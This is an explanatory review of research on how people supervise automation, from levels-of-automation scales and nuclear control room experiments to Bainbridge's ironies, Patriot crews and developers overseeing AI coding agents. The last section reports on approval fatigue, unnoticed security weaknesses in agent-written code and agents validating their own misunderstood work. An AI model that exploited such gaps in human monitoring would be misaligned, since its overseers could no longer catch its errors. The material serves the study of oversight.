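Johnson and colleagues doubt that any single scale can describe how people and machines work together. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy: being able to do a job without help, and being free from someone else's control. In their example, a slightly altered level 6, the computer can find the options, choose one and carry it out without help, but it acts only when the person asks it to. It is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second, and ranking it sixth out of ten doesn't show this.

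They also question the order of the levels. A computer that only lists options ranks below one that picks an option. But if the list omits options that the person has no other way of finding out about, the computer may have more influence over the decision than its low rank suggests.

Autonomy also depends on how broadly one defines the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle that completed the course was fully autonomous at that task, although it could not have gone to buy groceries. A vehicle that could follow a road but not deal with traffic was only partly autonomous at the same task, but would be fully autonomous if the task were to follow an empty road.

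For a 1998 experiment in a nuclear power plant simulator in Norway, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) tried to check the classifications by measuring how many automatic devices each scenario involved, how long they were active, and how much work the operators did in their place. None of the many formulas they tried reproduced the experts' classification, and by choosing a suitable formula they could justify almost any other. This is a serious problem for assigning a level to a whole job, but less so for the 1978 scale, which covered only one decision at a time.

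Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the American aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had also first given pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels. The airlines dropped it because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form a ladder. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. A 2014 workshop on automated drilling in the oil industry offers weaker evidence. A speaker asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

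Johnson and colleagues suggest asking instead what the person and the machine need from each other. Before approving an action, a person may need to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is. The computer needs the person's answer and any limits on what it may do. One level 5 system may give its reasons while another only displays a button marked "accept", so supervising them is different work. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical case and report no experiment, so it remains to be shown that designers who use it build better systems.

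Some scales are still useful despite these objections. For example, drivers can tell from a car's SAE level whether someone has to keep watching the road, because SAE built the scale around that question. But predicting how well a driver will watch the road requires evidence about drivers.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Researchers call the predicted trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The reasoning is that the more a machine does, the less the people monitoring it know about the state of the process when they have to take over, which is similar to the 1951 warning about people who monitor machines.

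In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to test this. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation than another if it works at a higher level, at a later stage, or both. If one system works at a higher level and the other at a later stage, the two can't be ranked, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

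Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, then by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly got the same rank. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

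A tau of 1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation and people perform better at the highest than at the other two, which do not differ. Performance is then better with more automation in two of the three pairs and tied in the third. The usual correction for ties gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, and several of the experiments have this value, with a plus or a minus sign. Tau measures only the direction and consistency of an effect, so a significant improvement of 2% counts as much as one of 50%.

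Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | .0005 |
| Main task, after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | .031 |
| Second task done at the same time, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | .042 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

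As the lumberjack effect predicts, more automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse situation awareness and worse performance after the automation broke down.

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for its costs. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and are legitimate when researchers have a clear prediction. In a two-tailed test the p-values would double, and only the improvement in routine performance would still be significant at the usual .05 level. The results also varied a good deal. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, two found that it improved with more automation and four found no effect.

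Onnasch and colleagues separately analysed six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The trade-off looked far steeper in these experiments, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, so designers who worry about breakdowns should leave people some part in deciding and acting. They rejected the advice to aim for a medium level of automation, because every increase seemed to have some drawback.

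The −0.90 should be read with caution because at least three of the six experiments seem to have had no result for performance after a breakdown. Two of the others had values of −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.9 on their own. Onnasch and colleagues also chose this dividing line after seeing the results, so the line is better treated as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

### Tests in nuclear control rooms

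The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who had typically learned a simple task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the results may not apply to professionals doing complex work. They have studied such work for about twenty years, mostly in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, and report three studies that are relevant to the prediction.

The first study, in 2009, looked for cases in which operators were out of the loop. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and did the basic monitoring, while operators who had never worked with such automation stepped in when systems failed. An expert watching the operators pressed a button whenever they seemed to be out of the loop. Using these records, measures of performance and situation awareness, videos and interviews, the researchers found 17 cases in which the operators were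 probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study varied factors such as the displays and the complexity of the scenarios, but apparently not the level of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

A 2002 study in a French simulator compared three degrees of automation for operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that operators follow. People worked more efficiently with more automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014). Automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Judging by the F statistic, the study probably had no more than 13 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that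 the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, although they list them as licensed operators in their summary table.

The strongest of the three, also from 2002, used licensed crews and four degrees of procedure automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after failures.

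The rise in situation awareness only just reached significance (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05). Jamieson and Skraaning call it large, but their effect size of 0.30 (partial eta-squared) comes from a test for a steady trend across the four conditions. The overall F value corresponds to about 0.11. They also discuss two possible weaknesses. The measure of situation awareness was unfamiliar, and differences between scenarios could have hidden real effects. They reply that the measure had worked in another experiment and that similar studies in the same laboratory had found the expected effects.

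Jamieson and Skraaning then considered their two procedure experiments together with the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students as participants. The taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average about 0.2, well below the 0.51 for the whole meta-analysis. On this evidence, even the benefit of automation looks less certain for complex work.

The comparison is much less informative about breakdowns, because at least three of the six experiments have no entry for them. One important gap concerns Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots in a full simulator. Onnasch and colleagues cite it as an example of the trade-off, since the pilots did better when the automation worked and worse when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning's table counts it only as a benefit for routine performance. The gap comes from the meta-analysis, which counted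 performance after a failure only when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand.

By contrast, Tao's comparison of paper, electronic and computer-based nuclear emergency procedures found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as also mixed, with some studies reporting the same workload as in manual driving.

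The nuclear studies show that more automation does not always reduce situation awareness, even where a general theory predicts that it will. Professionals may still face the trade-off, because small experiments often miss real effects and very few experiments have tested what professionals do when different degrees of automation fail.

### Refine the levels or drop them?

David Kaber of North Carolina State University, whose work includes several of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, started a debate about levels of automation in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the issue as a response to concerns that research methods were lagging behind the technology. As Jamieson and Skraaning summarise his paper, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels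 had given inconsistent results and that models of how individuals process information might not describe operators in complex systems. He proposed developing more detailed models. Until something better came along, he argued, designers should keep using the levels because they were handy and the best that human factors researchers had to offer.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not handy, particularly for designing a nuclear plant. They doubt that more detail will help, because more detailed models need more data on human performance, and Price predicted in 1985 that such data would probably never exist. They also borrow an argument from Jordan, the early critic of the Fitts list, that when hard work in a science leads nowhere, the concepts may be at fault and more facts will not help. They would consider giving up levels of automation even without a replacement.

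In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens helped write both the 2000 paper and the meta-analysis, and so is not neutral, but Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far those predictions extend.

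Kaber's defence works better for describing automation than for predicting its effects. A rough description can be useful if people know what it leaves out, but a wrong prediction can do harm. Control room designers might withhold automation that would have helped the crew, or count on a medium level to keep people alert. Because the results with professionals conflict, it is safer to test the actual design with the people who will use it, and to include breakdowns in the test.

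Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build prototypes and test them in simulators. This has led them to questions that do not arise from a scale of levels. One is whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest. Another is whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should be able to hear the exchange.

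## What does a human supervisor of automation do?

Sheridan's group at MIT defined supervisory control in 1978, in the same project that produced the ten levels of automation. They described a hierarchy with a person at the top and, below the person, a device with sensors, motors and a computer. The device can make decisions and control itself for short periods and under restricted conditions. The person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or operates it directly. An operator who works through one coordinating computer, instead of dealing with many automated systems separately, is in this position.

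### Two computers and two loops

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the American National Research Council, divides the computing between two machines. A human-interactive computer accepts the person's instructions, displays results and may offer advice. A task-interactive computer controls the equipment. With a remote manipulator, the human-interactive computer is beside the operator and the task-interactive computer is with the arm. On an airliner, the flight management computer corresponds roughly to the human-interactive computer, and the autopilot to the task-interactive one.

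As in the example climb, one control loop runs inside another. The inner loop connects the task-interactive computer with the equipment and may repeat many times a second. The outer loop runs through the person, who may go minutes between instructions.

A strict definition of supervisory control requires that inner loop. Sheridan and Hennessy also give a broader definition that includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions without checking the results. They point out that the supervisor may not know which kind of system it is, because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer. For example, as long as the target stays in place, a robot arm that replays recorded movements looks the same as one that finds its target by touch.

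The computer can be very simple. For example, an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming as the doors close can press "door open" to override the automatic closing.

### Why delay led to supervisory control

By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown how badly delay affects remote control. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that Surveyor, an early American lunar lander, then demonstrated the problem on a real mission. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. An operator on Earth who makes 40 small movements and waits to see the result of each spends at least 104 seconds waiting. If a computer on the Moon carries out all 40 from a single instruction, the operator waits 2.6 seconds for the signals, plus the time the work takes.

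Delay is even worse for an operator who steers by feel. Some manipulators push back on the operator's hand with the force the remote arm meets. With a delay, the push arrives after the hand has moved, and Sheridan reports that this makes the arm unstable.

In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator deal with the delay by giving general instructions to a computer on the spot and leaving the details to it, as an employer does with a distant employee. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) applied the idea to undersea work. A vehicle that can dive to 6,100 metres can reach 98% of the ocean floor, but a cable that long is heavy and drags in the water. Without a cable the vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal and its reply take about eight seconds from that depth.

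Sheridan describes another remedy, which helps people who steer the arm themselves: drawing a predicted picture of the arm over the delayed video. The operator sees at once where a command should take the arm, and can make longer movements before stopping to check. A local computer can also react to a collision or a slipping object sooner than a distant person could, even when there is no delay.

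### From four roles to five

The 1978 account gave the supervisor four roles, and later versions added learning:

- **Planning:** deciding what the machine should do, perhaps after trying it on a simulation.
- **Teaching:** giving the computer its instructions.
- **Monitoring:** watching the computer carry them out, and making small adjustments.
- **Intervening:** stopping the machine, taking over by hand or starting a different task.
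- **Learning:** using the experience to plan better next time.

In 1979, Brooks and Sheridan compared the operator to a human supervisor who plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and trusts subordinates, but they still left out learning. Sheridan and Hennessy include learning in their report as the last step of a five-step cycle, which they credit to another work by Sheridan from 1984. In *Automation*, an undated statement on the field, Sheridan lists six functions, with "diagnosing" between monitoring and intervening.

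Learning turns the supervisor's list of duties into a cycle. Sheridan and Hennessy connect these duties through feedback that operates at different speeds. A pilot monitoring a descent may adjust the descent rate within seconds. If that is not enough, the pilot intervenes and gives the automation new instructions, which takes longer. After several rushed descents into the same airport, the pilot may start planning them earlier.

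A machine can take over part of a role. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, safety equipment in a nuclear plant responds automatically to extreme faults, and the operators take the follow-up actions. For less threatening faults, the operators do all the intervening.

Operators' trust in a system affects how much work it takes to supervise it. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whether or not that impression is correct. Operators who doubt a system spend extra time checking it, and beyond some point would rather do the job themselves.

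### Sharing and trading control

A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when one hands the task to the other. In the 1978 account, a computer that shares control can either relieve the operator by making the work easier or extend what the operator can do. After a trade, the computer either replaces the operator or backs up the operator in case they fail.

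In Brooks and Sheridan's example of sharing, the operator pushes a joystick in the direction the mechanical hand should go, and the computer works out how each joint must turn. They also proposed, but had not yet tested, a system for vehicles that drift while working. The computer would keep the hand still relative to an object such as a valve, so that only the operator's commands would move the hand closer or farther away.

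Whether control is shared or traded depends on how broadly one defines the task. In a VNAV descent, the pilots have traded control of the flight path to the automation. But they still operate the flaps and landing gear, so they share the broader task of flying the aircraft with the automation.

### Taking a nut off a bolt

Thurston Brooks developed SUPERMAN, a manipulator system, at MIT for a master's thesis supervised by Sheridan. The operator could steer the remote arm in several ways, including by moving a control arm that the remote arm copied. The operator could also write short programs by pressing buttons labelled with commands such as "grasp" and "open". To enter a position, the operator moved the arm there and pressed a button to record it.

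One of these programs removes a nut from a bolt. In plain words, it runs as follows:

1. Treat every position as relative to where the hand is when the program starts.
2. Go to the starting position on the nut and grip it with a force of 200 units.
3. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
4. Pull away from the bolt by 300 units.
5. If the resistance is more than 100 units, the nut is still on. Push back by 300 units, open the hand and return to step 2.
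6. Otherwise stop, holding the nut.

If a nut comes free after five half-turns, the computer goes through steps 2 to 5 four times, and on the fifth pull it meets little resistance and stops. The computer has checked the force five times in the inner loop after a single command from the operator.

All six steps are things the operator taught the computer. The operator's other roles come before and after them:

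| What the operator does | Role |
|---|---|
| Decides to write one program for nuts in any position, and a separate one for dropping the nut in a box | Planning |
| Records the positions, sets the forces and enters steps 1 to 6 | Teaching |
| Moves the hand to a particular nut by hand control and presses the button that starts the program | Teaching, then trading control to the computer |
| Watches the arm on video, and a marker on the screen that moves down the list of commands | Monitoring |
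| Presses "stop" or pulls on the control arm | Intervening |
| Changes the program after seeing how it worked | Learning, in the terms of 1984 |

The monitoring is necessary because the program tests only for resistance. If the hand slipped off the nut, it would also meet little resistance when it pulled, so the program would stop as if it had succeeded. An operator watching the video could see that the hand was empty.

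Brooks and Sheridan's SUPERMAN locks the control arm while a program runs, so the two arms are in different positions when the operator pulls on the control arm to intervene. If the remote arm immediately started copying the control arm again, it would jump. SUPERMAN therefore keeps the difference in position at the moment of takeover, then gradually removes it. The operator can speed this up but cannot leave the takeover state until the arms' positions match.

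Brooks and Sheridan compared the system with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, including fetching tools, removing nuts and digging. They concluded that supervisory control improved on every kind except the best, in which the remote arm copies the operator's arm and the operator feels the forces. In their results, however, people collecting samples and digging were also faster with manual control when the remote arm copied their movements but they could not feel the forces.

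The experiments were small, with no more than three people doing any one task, and Brooks was the most experienced participant. Nobody ran the nut-removal task under supervisory control for the comparison. Brooks and Sheridan instead calculated that time by adding the time people took to reach the nut by hand to the computer's fixed running time. They also had no results with delayed signals, the condition that had inspired the idea, because that part of the work was not ready in time. They argued plausibly that a delay could only make manual control look worse, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

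Supervising also made a new mistake possible. When collecting samples, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer carried the sample to the wrong bucket.

### How often should a supervisor look?

A supervisor with several things to monitor has to divide attention among them. In the 1960s John Senders treated each look at a dial as a sample of a changing signal. By a theorem from communications engineering, an observer can reconstruct a signal from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency, W:

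looks per second > 2W

If a dial's fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds, W is 0.05 cycles per second and the observer needs to look slightly more often than every 10 seconds. The same rule can be used to work out when one person has too much to watch. Three dials with frequencies of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 cycles per second need about 0.7 looks per second between them. If each look takes a second, the observer is busy 70% of the time. A fourth dial with a frequency of 0.2 would raise that to 110%, which is more than one person can do. In Senders's experiments, practised observers looked more often at faster dials, but they looked at slow ones more than the theorem requires and at fast ones less.

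However, a supervisor rarely needs to reconstruct a signal completely, and looking takes time that could be spent on other tasks. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the best overall payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. The method calculates, before a look, how much that look is expected to improve the next decision.

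A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose each look costs *c*, and the expected squared error is zero just after a look and then grows by *v* every minute. If the supervisor looks every *T* minutes, the average cost per minute is:

cost = c/T + vT/2

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the average error. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/v). With invented values of *c* = 8 and *v* = 1, the best interval is four minutes:

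| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking | Cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The best interval would fall to two minutes if the error grew four times as fast, and rise to eight if the penalty for each look were four times as large.

*Supervisory sampling and control* compared people with the optimal strategy in a similar task. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it, and their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error. They tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. This may have worsened their scores only slightly, since in the example above, looking every three minutes instead of every four raises the total by only about 4%. Outside the laboratory, frequent looks can also catch a fault that the supervisor's model of the process does not include.

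### How many machines can one person supervise?

Because one human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, a single person can in principle supervise several machines. Researchers call the largest number that one person can manage the fan-out. A common estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to get it ready to be left alone again:

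fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The supervisor spends 30 seconds on the first drone and then has 120 seconds for four others before the first needs attention again. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes fan-out using activity time instead of neglect time. If activity time covers the whole 150-second cycle, dividing it by 30 gives the same answer.

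Five drones is an upper limit, because this supervisor is never free. If one drone needs 40 seconds instead of 30, the next has to wait. The schedule also leaves no time for planning, learning or watching the fleet as a whole, so it covers only some of the supervisor's roles.

A corrected version of the fan-out formula adds waiting time to interaction time. With 30 seconds of waiting per cycle, the fan-out falls to 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3. The correction makes most sense if the supervisor spends those 30 seconds working out what the drone has been doing. It is harder to justify when the drone is waiting in a queue, because the supervisor is then busy with another drone and the formula counts that time twice.

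Xu and colleagues tested a display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. Six professional pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, and supervised fleets of up to 15 simulated drones. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, and the pilots could change a route or fly one drone by hand while the rest carried on. Xu and colleagues measured the pilots' situation awareness and found that they could maintain it while managing 5 to 10 drones. With more drones, the pilots' mental load increased, and they increasingly waited for problems to appear before acting.

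This result is compatible with the formula but does not test it. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, a fan-out of 5 to 10 implies a neglect time of 120 to 270 seconds, and a test would have to measure both times beforehand. The formula also cannot describe the change in the pilots' behaviour. It gives a number beyond which supervision fails, but the pilots with larger fleets kept supervising in a different and less informed way. The range itself is only a rough guide because it comes from a simulation with six pilots.

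The display's design probably affects the number too. An early version of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on a selected drone, turned the view and followed it. Pilots reached that drone faster but said they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler movement.

How long it takes to understand a machine's situation also depends on the kind of machine. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around one simulated vehicle at a time. They rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher with a drone than with a ground vehicle. Up to three hazards approached in either case, but they could come at the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and at the ground vehicle from only eight positions at one height. The difference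 in ratings may therefore reflect the number and layout of the positions as well as the type of vehicle. A vest that vibrated to show a hazard's location improved the awareness ratings without adding to workload.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a designer should not use an interaction time measured with ground vehicles to decide how many drones to give one person, although the researchers did not study how many vehicles a person can supervise.

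### Goals, information and time

The sampling and fan-out models assume that the supervisor knows the goal. Sheridan's calculation needs a payoff for every outcome, and a neglect time means little unless someone has decided what counts as acceptable work. Sheridan and Hennessy write that engineers cannot quantify the criteria for good control in unusual situations in complex plants. They give this as one reason for having a human supervisor, so the models are hardest to apply in the situations where the supervisor matters most.

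The models also assume that looking at the display reveals the machine's state. In a hierarchy, each level hides much of its activity from the others. Sheridan and Hennessy consider this efficient in normal operation, but it can make a fault very hard to understand. Looking more often at the mode annunciation would not have helped the crew that climbed to 28,500 feet by mistake, because the display did not show the altitude they needed.

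Finally, the supervisor needs time to act. When SUPERMAN's operator pressed "stop", the arm stayed where it was until the operator decided what to do. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a pilot who intervenes has to work out what went wrong while the situation is still changing.

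## How well do people monitor automation and take over from it?

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is, and fly the aircraft by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes all three harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants run from control rooms, with some examples from cockpits.

### Bainbridge's ironies

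The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer can automate only the tasks he or she knows how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which may have little to do with one another. This is leftover allocation, and the remaining tasks usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth, as the 1951 report had, and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

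Monitoring a computer's decisions is harder still. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge questioned whether human judgment that was not good enough to make the decision could be good enough to check it, and called this monitoring "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general claim, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a pilot who could not calculate an efficient descent can still see that the aircraft has gone below its assigned altitude.

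Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank has a slowly worsening leak, and a controller keeps opening the inlet valve wider to hold the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

An operator who does notice the fault needs three things in order to take over:

- **Manual skill.** Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot in both directions. Skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If it then starts to swing, the operator may not know whether the cause is the fault or clumsy control.
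- **Knowledge of how the process works.** People build this up by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely need it.
- **Knowledge of what the process is doing now.** Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm may have to act without that preparation.

Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice and so may need the most spending on training. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often learned the job by doing it manually, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would not have that experience.

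Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine can shut it down automatically, but this doesn't work in an aircraft.

### Evidence for and against the argument

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument with no new experiment, and the studies it cites have mixed results on whether automation helps. Ephrath reported in 1980 that a system performed worse when a computer helped the operators. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that automation probably helps most when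 the workload is high. But operators may not want it then. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people let a computer assign most of the tasks when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

Johannsen and Rouse found that the autopilot's effect on how deeply pilots planned depended on the problem. With the autopilot on, pilots planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, perhaps because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have freed them to think about it, which is an advantage for someone who may have to take over. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also found that people generally performed better with more automation as long as it worked, with some evidence of lower workload.

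In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish a control loop from an information loop. A pilot who plans ahead while the autopilot flies is out of the first but still in the second. They interpret a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly about the information loop. If they are right, a display that keeps the operator informed could prevent some of the harm without giving the operator anything to control, though it would not preserve manual skill.

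Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people and AI systems working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved decisions. Combinations lost performance where the AI was better than the people and gained where it was not. This supports the doubt behind Bainbridge's "impossible task", that people can improve on the decisions of a machine that outperforms them. People may still gain from the machine, because a combination can do better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

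### Patriot missile crews

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, discusses Patriot, an air defence system that the army introduced in the early 1980s. Its computer contains some of the logic for deciding what to shoot at, and operators can run the system in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. Switching to automatic gives control to the computer until the operator takes it back.

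In both Gulf wars, operators monitored Patriot as it engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode. Hawley and colleagues count these engagements as successes, but also report an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the war that began in 2003. They blame these attacks on track misclassification, in which the system wrongly identified objects it was following.

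The crews' job resembled the one Bainbridge described. The computer was deciding partly because the missiles came in so fast, and a monitor needed time and another source of information about the object to catch a wrong classification. But the report's explanation covers only the system's error, so it cannot show whether the operators trusted Patriot too much, had lost skills or had no time to intervene.

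Hawley and colleagues rely mostly on research from other fields for the human side of the problem. They cite results by Rovira and colleagues showing that the more reliable automation is, the more performance suffers when it fails. They warn of complacency, meaning trusting automation more than it deserves, but excessive distrust is also a problem. Experiments by Lee and Moray showed that trust recovers slowly after automation fails. Automation can also reduce communication within a crew, so its members may be out of practice at coordinating when they suddenly have to.

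Hawley and colleagues conclude that supervision works only if a skilled operator interacts with the system fairly continuously and meaningfully. This is hard to arrange when an engagement is too fast for a person. Crews can still practise in simulators and decide beforehand when to use the automatic mode.

### How people supervise coding agents

Many software developers now supervise AI agents that write and run code. The developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. This exchange is called a turn. Developers can approve actions one at a time, let the agent run, or interrupt it.

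Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks permission by default before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone does not show fatigue, because someone who read every request carefully would also accept 93% if 93% were harmless.

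Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the 1978 scale, this is roughly a move from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and then informs the person.

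Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default setting they dislike. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not.

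People who supervise coding agents also have a lot to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each request led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes.

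In the same study, when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. An "expert" here is someone who knows the subject of the task, whether or not they have used the agent much. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. This fits Bainbridge's view that people need knowledge of a process to deal with its failures. However, the ratings of expertise and success are not independent, because Claude made both from the same transcript and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user.

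### Evidence from outside the company

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back much more often after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users either interrupted or pushed back in about half of all turns.

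Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The difference surprised Baumann and colleagues, although the two studies cover different users and periods. Baumann's sample of early adopters working on public projects may not represent developers in general, but it does not depend on a company's account of its own product.

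Frequent objections do not guarantee good results. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automatic scanner found more new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines:

| Who wrote the code | New weaknesses per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Developer | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent together | 0.15 |
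| Agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

The projects may have differed in other ways, so the table does not prove that weaker supervision caused the difference. But it suggests that developers can object to much of an agent's work and still miss faults that are hard to see.

Some developers also ask the agent to help them supervise it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions with two other coding tools, in which developers had the agent do some of the work of understanding and validating code. An agent that misunderstood the task may then write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

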